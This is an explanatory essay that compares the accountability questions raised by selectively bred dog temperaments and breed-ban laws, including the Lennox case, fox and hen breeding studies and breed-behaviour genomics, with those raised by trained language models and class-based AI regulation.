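# Dog breeding, breed bans and accountability for trained AI models

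## What are bred dispositions, breed laws and trained models?

Selective breeding means choosing which animals reproduce so that a wanted trait becomes more common or stronger in later generations. People have bred dogs this way for centuries, for behaviour as well as looks, and for nearly all of that time they knew nothing about genes. Some governments now ban or restrict whole groups of dogs because of their breed or appearance. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Language models, which are programs that produce text, get their behaviour from training rather than from instructions written by the companies that build them, and governments have begun to make rules for groups of these models.

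In May 2010, dog wardens in Belfast seized a family's dog, Lennox, as a suspected pit bull terrier, a type that Northern Ireland had banned in 1991. His owner appealed against the order to destroy him. In *Carolyn Barnes v Belfast City Council*, the county court judge, Rodgers (2011), recorded that the warden knew of no report that Lennox had ever bitten anyone, but found that he had lunged at the warden and at two experts who came to assess him, injuring none of them. The judge dismissed the appeal, and the council had Lennox put down in July 2012, after what the Associated Press called a two-year legal fight. In The Irish Times' *Worldwide campaign to save Lennox fails as dog put down*, the council cites its expert's view that Lennox was among the most dangerous dogs the expert had met, while the owner insists that Lennox never attacked anyone.

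The more recent AI case began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US export-control directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's news item *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The directive did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* confirms. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

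The directive is only loosely comparable to the pit bull ban. It named a very small group of models and sorted users by nationality. But like the ban, it required no evidence about the individual case. A foreign customer who used Fable 5 to draft letters lost access on the same day and on the same terms as one who might have used it for harm.

### Dispositions, breeds and dog law

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as biting when cornered. A dog can have this tendency for years and never show it if nobody corners him, so a clean bite record does not settle whether he has it. Lennox had lived with a child for about five years, and his owner reported no difficulties. When David Ryan, a behaviour expert who had earlier acted for the owner, assessed him, all went well until Ryan reached over him to attach a lead. Lennox then lunged, growled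 and snapped. A later expert for the owner, a trainer named Fisher, spent almost eighteen minutes with Lennox before he left the van, let the lead slip twice, and saw nothing to worry her. The council's expert, a former police dog handler named Tallack, accepted that a temperament test shows only how the dog is on the day.

Breeders shape dispositions by selecting for behavior. A breeder who keeps the pups that chase and sells the ones that don't can strengthen chasing without knowing what in the animal produces it, and may change other traits without noticing. People set up and steer this process, but nobody designs the disposition that results.

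Strictly, a breed is a registered line of animals with known ancestry. In British dog law, a type is any dog that looks enough like the listed kind. Rodgers explained that the statute uses the word "type" because no breed called Pit Bull Terrier exists, and that a dog counts as one if it meets set physical criteria. American usage is looser still. In Straight Arrow's *Who gets to own a pit bull?*, advocates describe "pit bull" as a catch-all for several distinct breeds, including the American Pit Bull Terrier, and for any mongrel with a blocky head. The judge's remark that no such breed exists therefore fits the British statute better than it fits dog breeding in general.

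According to the UK government's guidance, *Controlling your dog in public*, whether a dog is a banned type depends on what it looks like, not on its breed or name. A dog's type can therefore change as it grows. In October 2026 the government opened a scheme for owners in England and Wales who had registered their dogs as XL Bullies, another banned type, and now believed the dogs did not fit the description. Campaigners quoted in Vet Times' *XL bully certificate withdrawal scheme welcomed* (2026) pointed out that some of these dogs were puppies when the ban came in, and that their owners could hardly have known how they would turn out.

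A breed-specific law bans or restricts dogs because of their breed or type, whatever the individual dog has done. These laws differ so much in severity that the term alone gives little idea of what a city requires. *Evaluating the prevalence and effectiveness of breed-specific legislation*, Trembath's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, reviews municipal ordinances in the United States and proposes standard names for their provisions. A declaration labels a breed dangerous in advance, a restriction puts conditions on owning it, a ban forbids it, and a grandfather clause exempts animals that residents already own. Of the 945 ordinances left after Trembath removed errors, repeals and a few that she could not classify, 505 contained a declaration, 741 a restriction and 513 a ban on at least one breed, with many falling under more than one heading. Of the bans, 338 had a grandfather clause.

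Places with breed laws usually have laws about conduct too. In Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, section 3 deals with attacks and section 1 with prohibited types. Police can seize a dog under section 1 even when it is not acting dangerously and nobody has complained. Devon and Cornwall Police made 357 section 1 seizures between 2020 and 2025, according to Okehampton Today's *Devon & Cornwall Police seize over 350 dogs of banned breeds*, and assessors later found that 107 of the dogs were not of a prohibited type. The force had no figures on how many had ever been aggressive towards people, and did not need them to seize a dog under section 1.

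The law can hold both a dog's breeder and its keeper responsible. The breeder chose the dog's parents. The keeper has the dog in their possession or control, and may be neither its breeder nor its owner. The Northern Irish statute applies to both, since it forbids breeding from a listed type and, after 30 November 1991, having one. In practice, the person taken to court is often the one the dog lived with. Carolyn Barnes was convicted as Lennox's keeper, and whoever bred him took no part in the case.

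### How a language model gets its behaviour

Given the text so far, a language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and a separate rule then picks one. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units that make up the model's network.

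The developers choose the data, the scoring rule and the training procedure, along with the size and layout of the network. The weights come out of what happens next. Training starts from more or less random values. The model receives a stretch of text, and the scoring rule penalises it according to the probability it gave to the piece that really came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 10 per cent costs about 2.3 and one of 50 per cent about 0.7. An optimiser, which is an ordinary numerical routine, then works out for every weight which direction would lower the penalty, and moves it a little that way:

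new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a single weight, *L* is the penalty and η is a small step size. The optimiser repeats this update a huge number of times. No person decides that a given weight should be 0.31 rather than 0.29.

This is true even of tiny networks. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) works with a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor. He describes a controller trained by an optimiser as a black box in which no one can explain why any single number has its value. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) presents a teaching tool in which learners supply a small body of text, pick a model size and watch the output go from random characters to increasingly coherent sentences within minutes, without writing any of the weights themselves.

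After the main round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on narrower data. They might train a general model on radiological images, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Each round changes the weights, which then stay fixed until the next. The output still varies, because the model computes probabilities for possible next words and the rule for picking one usually involves chance. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that follows "Harry" sometimes with "Potter" and sometimes with "Truman". A model's disposition is therefore how often it produces a given kind of output in given circumstances.

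Since November 2026, the statement that nobody writes a model's weights has needed a qualification. Researchers at MIT coined the term weight-space programming for having a large language model read and edit another network's weights directly, without an optimiser. Oksanen had two commercial models do this to his steering network, and the controllers they wrote drove a real tractor. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent add exact multiplication of numbers up to 20 digits long to two small language models. The agent inserted new components and, in nearly every session, left the original weights unchanged. In the final test, the altered models made no errors on numbers longer than any the agent had been able to try.

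These are narrow skills, added to models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) set several leading models 42 tasks of this sort and concluded that the best could read small networks and write working control policies, but could not yet patch language models. The two results conflict somewhat, probably in part because the agent in Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments had a detailed manual and a budget of test runs. In neither case did anyone come close to writing a large model's general temperament by hand.

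An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which developers or outsiders run before or after release. A model class is a group of models that a rule treats alike because they share a name, a developer, a measured capability or an amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is the amount of computation at which a law takes effect. A class defined by computation can include models from many firms, even models that do not exist yet, and in that respect it is closer to a banned type of dog than the two-model directive of June 2026 was. Rules may also apply to a system instead of a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and filters. The same model can behave quite differently in two systems.

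### Knowing what, knowing why, and being able to change it

People who claim to understand an animal or a machine may mean that they know what it usually does, that they know why it does it, or that they can change it. Arguments about responsibility go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

People could predict how Lennox would behave with strangers without agreeing on the cause. Nearly everyone who dealt with him, including his owner and her expert, Fisher, accepted that he was bad with strangers. Ryan thought that the dog lacked confidence, probably from birth. Barnes said that he had changed after a group of youths threatened her and her daughter. Fisher noticed that his ears were not level and wondered about pain. These explanations could all be true, and the court did not need to choose between them. The warden who looked after him said that medication had "mellowed" him, which was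 some change even without an agreed cause, but she also thought that his faults were beyond correcting.

The balance is different with AI models, because developers have far more power to alter them. A firm that dislikes what a model does can run another round of fine-tuning and check whether the behaviour has become rarer. Developers are much less able to explain the behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, and says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in real use. So a developer may be able to change a disposition without being able to explain it or fully predict when it will show.

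A successful change is also easy to mistake for an explanation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a weight edit that raises a test score may have been found by trying things until one worked, not by understanding the network. Dog trainers and breeders can also get results without knowing why their methods work. Many of Rivadeneira Quintero's modules are an exception, because the agent designed them to follow a stated method. One module, for problems about whether a walk ends where it began, adds up the moves and answers yes if they cancel out. People can explain what that small piece of the network does and why, and can alter it, but the billion or so weights around it are as opaque as before.

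### Who answers, and for what

Bred dogs and trained models both raise the question of who is accountable for a disposition nobody designed. People are normally accountable for what they intended or carelessly allowed, and a bred or trained tendency fits neither description well. A dog's breeder chose its parents but may never have met the grown dog, while its keeper knows the dog but had no part in its ancestry. A language model involves the developer that trained it, often a second firm that built a product on it, and the person using the product. The developer can change the weights but may never see the use that went wrong, while the firm that sees the use may have no access to the weights. How accountable each of them should be depends a good deal on which of the three kinds of knowledge the law requires.

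The other question is whether rules should apply to classes or to individuals. Officials can apply a class rule before anyone gets hurt and without studying each case, but it will also catch harmless members of the class and miss dangerous individuals outside it. A rule about individuals avoids that, but it requires either a harmful act or a test that people can trust. Rodgers saw the 1991 legislation as a break with the past because it banned types "rather than dealing with the actions of individual dogs".

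A law can take account of both a dog's type and its conduct. Until 2011, a court in Northern Ireland that convicted someone of keeping a banned type had to order the dog's destruction. After the law changed, the court could spare a dog if the owner proved it would not be a danger to the public. The dog Lennox came before the court because of his looks, but his conduct and the burden of proof on his owner decided the result. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI models, in which a model's class determines only whether it needs testing and who has to prove what.

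## How did breeders shape temperament without knowing the genetics?

Breeders could strengthen a trait without understanding how it was inherited because offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin had no correct theory of inheritance either. He began *The Origin of Species* with farm animals and pigeons because breeders had already quickly produced changes similar to those he thought nature produced slowly.

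Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change animals through breeding. In methodical selection, the breeder has a specific aim. Sir John Sebright, a pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six to get the head and beak. In unconscious selection, the breeder doesn't intend to change the breed. A man who keeps pointers, for example, tries to get good dogs and then breeds from the best of his own. Darwin thought that this habit, kept up for centuries, would alter any breed. He cited two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners had both bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Neither owner meant to change the breed, but the two flocks came to look like different varieties.

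The word "unconscious" can mislead here, because a keeper of pointers knows which dogs he is mating. He doesn't know the total effect of many such choices, most of them made by people he never met. In a passage reproduced on Darwin Online, Darwin gave reasons to think that breeders had unconsciously changed King Charles's spaniel to a large extent since that king's reign. He also explained that such changes go unnoticed because people seldom have old measurements or drawings to compare. Temperament is even harder to compare, since a painter can record the shape of a spaniel's head but hardly how readily it bit.

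Darwin also noticed that traits change together. He wrote that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with short beaks have small feet. A breeder who keeps selecting one peculiarity will therefore almost certainly modify other parts without meaning to, owing to what he called "the mysterious laws of the correlation of growth". Darwin could not explain these laws, but breeders in the twentieth century could at least measure the correlations.

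### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will move when a breeder chooses the parents:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the average of the population they came from. *R*, the response, is how far their offspring's average lies above that same population average. *h*², the heritability, is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Strictly, the equation uses only the part of that share that parents pass on dependably, because some genetic effects depend on combinations of genes that break up in each generation.

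Suppose dogs in some population average 50 points on a calmness test, and a breeder picks parents averaging 60. If heritability is 0.3, the pups should average about 53. The parents' other seven points came from things they could not pass on, such as a good upbringing or a lucky day at the test.

This calculation doesn't involve genes, and a breeder can also use it in reverse to estimate heritability. If parents 10 points above average produce pups 3 points above average, the heritability was about 0.3. A breeder who has never heard of heritability uses the same pattern whenever he notices that good dogs have fairly good pups.

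The equation has limits. A heritability estimate applies to one population in one environment, so a figure from kennel dogs may not hold for family pets. Selection tends to use up the variation it depends on, so later forecasts are less reliable than early ones. The equation also predicts only the average response, not the temperament of any particular pup.

### Traits that nobody selected

Two traits can change together because a single gene affects both, which geneticists call pleiotropy, or because the genes behind them lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together. The genetic correlation, *r*, measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 the traits are genetically independent. Below 0, breeding to increase one decreases the other.

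The correlated response is the change in a trait that breeders did not select for. To calculate it, they usually divide the selection differential by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to get the selection intensity, *i*. If the selected trait has a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the best fifth of the population gives an intensity of about 1.4.

Call the selected trait X and the other one Y. Selection raises the offspring's genetic value for X by *i* × *h*ₓ² × σₓ, which is just the breeder's equation with *S* written as *i* × σₓ. Each unit of that gain brings *r* × (*a*ᵧ / *a*ₓ) units of genetic gain in Y, where *a* is the standard deviation of the genetic values. Since *a* equals *h* × σ for each trait, most of the terms cancel and leave:

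correlated response in Y = *i* × *h*ₓ × *h*ᵧ × *r* × σᵧ

Suppose the selection intensity is 1.4, both traits have a heritability of 0.30, and their genetic correlation is 0.4. Each *h* is the square root of 0.30, so the two multiply to 0.30. The selected trait moves 1.4 × 0.30, or 0.42 standard deviations a generation. The trait nobody is watching moves 1.4 × 0.30 × 0.4, or about 0.17, which is two-fifths as far.

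A shift of 0.17 standard deviations in the average matters more at the extremes. Suppose the unwatched trait is irritability, and a dog is dangerous if it scores two standard deviations above the original average. About 2.3 per cent of dogs do so at the start. The figure rises to 3.4 per cent after one generation, 12 per cent after five and 37 per cent after ten, provided that the variation and the correlation stay the same, which they rarely do for that long. A breeder with a few litters a year could not notice the first generation's change from one dog in 44 to one in 30.

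The direction of a side effect is hard to guess without data. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* collects results from farm animals that go in both directions. Selection for high egg production made hens more dominant and aggressive, while hens that used feed efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones. In pigs, selection for fast lean growth favoured more fearful and excitable lines and made some of the meat pale and watery. Breeders got these unwanted traits because they were measuring muscle.

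### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to test an explanation for the domestication syndrome, a cluster of traits found in many domestic animals that includes floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and longer breeding seasons. He suspected that the whole cluster followed from selection for tameness. He reasoned that the genes governing fear and aggression act through hormones and brain chemistry, which also shape an animal's early development.

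Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later took over, described the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. At sexual maturity each fox got a grade. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that put up with handling into Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into Class I. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

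In later years the team bred no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the male foxes and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would reflect breeding and not handling. To separate the effects of genes and upbringing, they also swapped newborns and transplanted embryos between mothers. They concluded that about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against the experimenter was genetic.

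Elite pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, they made up 70 to 80 per cent. Trut's later Scientific American article, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, gives a figure of 2 per cent for the sixth generation.

These figures allow a rough check on the breeder's equation. Keeping the top 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.7. With a heritability of 0.35, tameness should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations a generation. If tameness follows a bell curve and "elite" means passing a fixed mark on it, the elite shares imply a rise of nearly 0.3 a generation between the sixth and the tenth, and about 0.05 a generation over the next ten. The equation therefore predicts the right direction but overstates the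 speed, especially in later generations. Several things could explain the gap. The heritability estimate may include genetic effects that parents do not pass on dependably, and the team limited inbreeding partly by bringing in foxes from commercial farms, which would have diluted the gains.

Some of the changes that came with tameness were clearly related to it. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks in ordinary farm foxes, so they had longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were just over half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations the levels had halved again. Trut also reported changes with no obvious link to friendliness. From the eighth to tenth generations, some foxes had white patches, floppy ears or rolled tails, and later a few had short legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits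 were rare, appearing in anywhere from a few animals in a hundred to a few in ten thousand. The tame foxes matured about a month earlier and had one more pup per litter on average. Some mated out of season, which fur farmers had tried to achieve for decades, but none of the resulting pups reached adulthood.

Trut had written that Belyaev's founding foxes were farm animals, already tamer than wild ones, though popular retellings often say that he began with wild foxes and created all this in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the stock back to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the late 1800s. Those farmers selected for coat, including white markings, and a photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank with a calm silver fox in his arms.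 In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. When geneticists examined DNA inherited through the mother in 24 of the experimental foxes, all of it was of Canadian origin.

Lord and colleagues then set three conditions for calling a trait a by-product of selecting for tameness. The trait should appear or become much more common when selection begins, be clearly more common in the selected population, and be more likely in the tamer animals within that population. No trait in the fox experiment met all three. The table gives some of the frequencies they gathered from earlier reports, which did not indicate whether the differences were statistically significant.

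| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on the Canadian farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails do differ a good deal in frequency between the two groups of foxes. Lord and colleagues answer that both groups descend from few animals, and that chance alone can make a gene variant common or rare in a small population, a process called genetic drift. They found no data on whether the spotted foxes were also the tamer ones. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear did not go together. The experimenters also knew which traits Belyaev expected, and might have unknowingly favoured foxes that had them.

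In Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut disputed the argument but granted that some of the fur-farm foxes, less than 10 per cent, were not very fearful or aggressive. Wright and colleagues accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins, but objected in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that the three conditions were too strict and left out features almost all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only such feature with good evidence is tameness, which is part of what people mean by "domesticated". The critics of domestication syndrome seem to be right about floppy ears and white patches, since a trait that was present before the selection began cannot be wholly a product of it.

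Lord and colleagues still accept that the foxes' behaviour changed, and their history makes that change easier to understand. The breeder's equation describes selection on variation that already exists, and Belyaev's founders came from a line that included friendly foxes, so his selection made a rare temperament common. The history also makes side effects harder to prove than the popular story suggests. An unplanned change in a small bred population may come from genes that also affect temperament or from genetic drift, and the two look much the same from outside.

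### Muir's hens

Egg farming is a clearer case of breeders getting a temperament they did not want. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, more than 20 years of selection in a commercial line called Dekalb XL significantly raised egg production, but deaths from pecking, cannibalism and related injuries rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. Farmers commonly trim beaks to limit that damage.

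An example with invented numbers shows how choosing the best layers can do this. Nine quiet hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year. If one is replaced by a hen that drives the others from the food, the new hen lays 220 eggs and the other eight lay 185 each. The cage total falls from 1,800 to 1,700, but a breeder who compares individual records breeds from the aggressive hen because she laid the most. If her daughters all take after her, nine of them in a cage will lay only 100 eggs each, because each gains 20 from her own pushing and loses 15 to each of her eight cage-mates.

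Geneticists describe the problem by dividing a hen's genetic value in two. The direct effect, *D*, is what her genes do for her own output. The associative effect, *A*, a term that *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains, is what her genes do to each of her cage-mates. In a cage of *n* birds, her total contribution is:

*D* + (*n* − 1) × *A*

A bully with a direct effect (*D*) of 20 on its own performance and an effect (*A*) of −15 on each of its 8 cage mates has a total effect of 20 − 8 × 15, or −100. Individual selection favors a high *D* and ignores *A*. If birds with a high *D* tend to have a harmful *A*, which is a negative genetic correlation, then improving *D* worsens *A*, and the total harm grows with the number of birds in the cage.

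Breeding directly for survival does not easily solve this. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives heritabilities of mortality between 3.2 and 9.9 per cent, so the breeder's equation predicts slow progress. A hen may also survive because she pecked the others, and the paper points out that the usual methods, which ignore a bird's effect on the others, can increase mortality.

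In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole families rather than individual hens. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each cock together in a multiple-bird cage and kept or rejected each family on its joint results. Because the birds in a cage were sisters or half-sisters, they shared many tendencies, so a family of aggressive birds lowered its own results. An unselected control line with about as many breeders lived in single cages, where hens could not peck one another.

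Annual deaths in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent among controls in single cages. Average survival in the selected line rose from 169 to 348 days of the year. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer, although they also laid more often while alive. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and Muir called this speed his most surprising finding. He suggested that breeders might be able to stop trimming beaks.

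One weakness is that the control hens did not live in groups, so any improvement in the management of the group cages over those years would be mistaken for genetic progress. But it would take a very large change in management to account for a drop from 68 to 9 per cent, and results in other species give some support to selecting whole groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes flour beetles that responded to selection on population size, and thale cress that responded to selection on leaf area, when researchers chose whole groups but not when they chose individuals.

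Muir could select against pecking without finding a gene for it, because he noticed that a hen's own egg record left out her effect on her neighbours and chose a measure that included it. A dog breeder who judges dogs one at a time in a show ring is missing similar information, since the ring shows little about how a dog treats the children at home.

### One sire among the springers

Much of this evidence comes from foxes and hens because researchers can keep thousands of them in identical cages. To study pet dogs, they mostly have to ask the owners. For *National survey of owner-directed aggression in English Springer Spaniels* (2005), Reisner, Houpt and Shofer posted a questionnaire to 2,400 randomly chosen owners of adult springers on the American Kennel Club's register. Owners completed 1,053 of the 1,877 questionnaires that were delivered. Of the dogs, 48.4 per cent had growled at their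 owners or behaved more aggressively towards them, and 26.3 per cent had bitten a person. About two-thirds of the bites were to people the dog knew.

Aggression towards owners was associated with show rather than hunting lines, with a particular kennel, and with one popular sire from that kennel who appeared in the dogs' four-generation pedigrees. A popular sire is a male that many breeders use, often because he wins at shows. If he carries one copy of a rare gene variant, about half his pups will inherit it. Relying on a few sires also strengthens genetic drift, the effect of chance on how common each variant becomes. Drift is stronger when a population's effective size is smaller, and geneticists estimate that size as 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females). Twenty females and ten studs have an effective size of about 27, which falls below 4 if only one stud is used.

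So a single dog can easily spread a temperament that nobody wanted. The springer survey is consistent with that happening but does not establish it. The owners who replied may have been the ones with difficult dogs. Aggression was also associated with being male, being neutered and coming from a hobby breeder, and the survey data cannot separate the effect of the sire's genes from that of the homes and kennels where his descendants grew up. Reisner and colleagues called for further study of how springers inherit aggression.

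The difference between lines has some independent support. *Breed Differences in Canine Aggression* also found show-bred springers more aggressive than field-bred ones towards both strangers and owners, and took this to suggest a genetic influence. In another breed it found the opposite pattern for aggression towards owners, so breeding for shows does not by itself make dogs bad-tempered. More likely, particular ancestors happened to influence particular lines.

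Cocker spaniels provide a case much like those Darwin collected. *Environmental influences on the expression of aggressive behaviour in English Cocker Spaniels* compared 218 dogs with high aggression and 217 with low, and found that the aggressive dogs were more often solid-coloured. That might be a true correlated trait, or solid-coloured dogs might share more ancestors. The aggressive dogs were also more likely to have been ill in their first 16 weeks, and the owners of the gentler dogs tended to be older and more attached to them.

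Such problems are hard to catch in time. In the springer survey, aggression was more common among dogs over four years old, partly, no doubt, because older dogs have had more time to show it. A successful show dog may have sired many litters by that age. The breeders who used him could judge his looks and manners at two, but not how he would behave at six, let alone how his grandchildren would.

### What breeders could foresee

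Breeders who kept records could expect that mating calm dogs would produce calmer dogs on average, that progress would slow, and that stricter selection would speed it up. They could also see a bad trend once it was under way. A breeder of laying hens could count dead birds without understanding genetics, and once deaths had risen tenfold, not knowing the mechanism was a poor excuse for being surprised by more deaths in the next generation.

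Side effects were much harder to foresee, although not always impossible. The formula for the correlated response requires a genetic correlation, and estimating one means measuring both traits in many related animals. A breeder who scores only the coat can't estimate its correlation with temper. Forecasts were therefore often limited more by which traits breeders measured than by what they knew about genes, and breeders who recorded both traits could have predicted some side effects. They could not have predicted the direction of genetic drift in a small population from any records, because drift is random.

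An animal's record also depends on the conditions in which it was tested. A dog that has never bitten may never have been cornered, and a hen caged alone can have a perfect record but kill other hens if housed with them.

Even careful breeders could not rule out the occasional dangerous dog. If a temperament trait has a heritability of 0.3, knowing both parents' scores narrows the spread among their pups by only about 2 per cent, so a litter from two placid parents will vary almost as much as a random sample of dogs. Even if a breeder has raised 60 pups and none has bitten seriously, the true rate of serious biting in that line could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 pups with no serious bites, which is more than most breeders raise in a lifetime.

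## How much does a dog's breed say about its behaviour?

Breeders can shift the average temperament of a line, but pups from the same litter still differ a good deal. Knowing a dog's breed should therefore help predict its behaviour, but with a lot of uncertainty. Several teams of geneticists have tried to work out how much it helps.

Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, surveyed the owners of 18,385 pet dogs, about half of them purebred, through Darwin's Ark, a public research project. Owners answered up to 117 questions about their dogs' looks and habits. From the answers the team derived eight broad traits, such as sociability with people and "biddability", or how readily a dog follows directions. They also read the DNA of 2,155 dogs, many of them mongrels. The breed the owner had named made up the largest share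 of the dog's ancestry in 98.7 per cent of 304 registered purebreds.

Among purebred dogs of 78 breeds, breed explained about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The team calculated this by comparing how much breed averages differed with how much individual dogs differed for each question and trait, then taking the mean. The result is equivalent to a correlation of 0.3. Predicting each dog's score from its breed would give errors only about 5 per cent smaller than guessing the overall average for every dog. Breed was a weak predictor, but a better one than age, which explained about 2 per cent of the variation, sex, which explained about 1 per cent, or size, which explained almost none.

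Breed explained 3 to 25 per cent of the variation, depending on the behaviour. The figure was above 15 per cent for howling, retrieving, pointing and ease of training. Breed was almost no help in predicting agonistic threshold, the team's term for how easily something frightening, uncomfortable or annoying provokes a dog. Of the eight traits, this is probably the closest to what legislators worry about when they ban a breed.

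Even where breed matters, it only changes the odds for an individual dog. Owners placed 40 per cent of golden retrievers in the top quarter for sociability with people, compared with 22 per cent of mongrels. A family choosing a puppy might reasonably care about that difference, but six in ten golden retrievers are outside the top quarter. American pit bull terriers were 1.4 times as likely as a random dog to be in the top quarter, and German shepherds 0.78 times as likely. No behaviour was unique to one breed. Labradors howled less than any other breed, but 8 per cent of Labrador owners had a dog that howled at least sometimes.

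These findings rely on answers from owners, who know what their breed is supposed to be like. To reduce this problem, the team also looked at about 1,000 mongrels with less than 45 per cent of their ancestry from any single breed. People are bad at guessing the ancestry of such dogs, so breed stereotypes have less influence on the answers. Breed ancestry explained about 9 per cent of the variation in the eight traits here too, which suggests a real but modest genetic effect. Dogs with more border collie ancestry were more biddable, in line with the stereotype. Labrador ancestry made no difference to sociability with people, although owners of purebred Labradors rated their dogs as unusually sociable. The breed's reputation may have influenced those owners' answers, or the way they and their visitors treated the dogs.

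### Breed averages and individual dogs

In 2019, MacLean, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues had reported much larger numbers in *Highly heritable and functionally relevant breed differences in dog behaviour*. They combined owners' questionnaires on about 14,000 purebred dogs from 101 breeds with DNA from 5,697 other dogs. They estimated "among-breed heritability", the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic similarity between breeds. It averaged 0.51 across 14 traits, with estimates of 0.73 for trainability and 0.68 for aggression towards strangers. On average, these estimates were five times as high as earlier ones for the same traits within single breeds.

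One researcher, Noah Snyder-Mackler, worked on both papers, and their results are easier to reconcile than the headline numbers suggest, because averaging shrinks individual differences. Suppose 9 per cent of the variation in a trait lies between breeds and 91 per cent lies between dogs of the same breed. If a researcher averages 25 dogs from each breed, the individual variation shrinks to 91 ÷ 25, or about 3.6 per cent of the original total, while the variation between breeds stays at 9 per cent. Breed then accounts for 9 ÷ 12.6, or about 71 per cent, of the variation among the averages. With 100 dogs per breed the figure is 91 per cent, but breed still predicts little about any one dog.

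MacLean and colleagues gave each dog the average genetic profile of its breed, and they acknowledged that this approach can't resolve differences between individual dogs within a breed. A buyer therefore can't treat their 0.51 as the share of a puppy's future behaviour that its pedigree predicts. MacLean and colleagues also sampled 25 dogs from every breed, so a rare breed with an unusual temperament counted as much as the Labrador. In Darwin's Ark, common breeds dominated, much as they do in American homes. This difference probably also widened the gap between the two results.

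*Domestic dog lineages reveal genetic drivers of behavioral diversification* (2022), a study led by Emily Dutrow, a geneticist at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, grouped dogs by deeper ancestry. Her team used genetic data from more than 4,000 domestic, semi-feral and wild canids and behaviour surveys covering more than 46,000 dogs, and identified ten major lineages. According to Scientific American's *Deep Dive Ties Together Dog Genetics, Brain Physiology and Behavior*, these lineages matched eight behavioural groups, which let the team look for the parts of the genome that make a herding dog different from a guarding dog.

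This fits Morrill and colleagues' account of where the differences came from. Modern breeds are less than 160 years old, and for most of that time breeders have judged them largely on looks. The regions of DNA that the team linked to physical traits differed between breeds far more than randomly chosen regions did, but the regions linked to behaviour did not. The team concluded that the behaviour people associate with particular breeds mostly goes back thousands of years, to when people kept dogs for work. MacLean and colleagues had found signs of strong selection on all 14 behavioural traits they studied. Both findings can be right, because Morrill and colleagues' test was not designed to detect selection from before the breeds existed.

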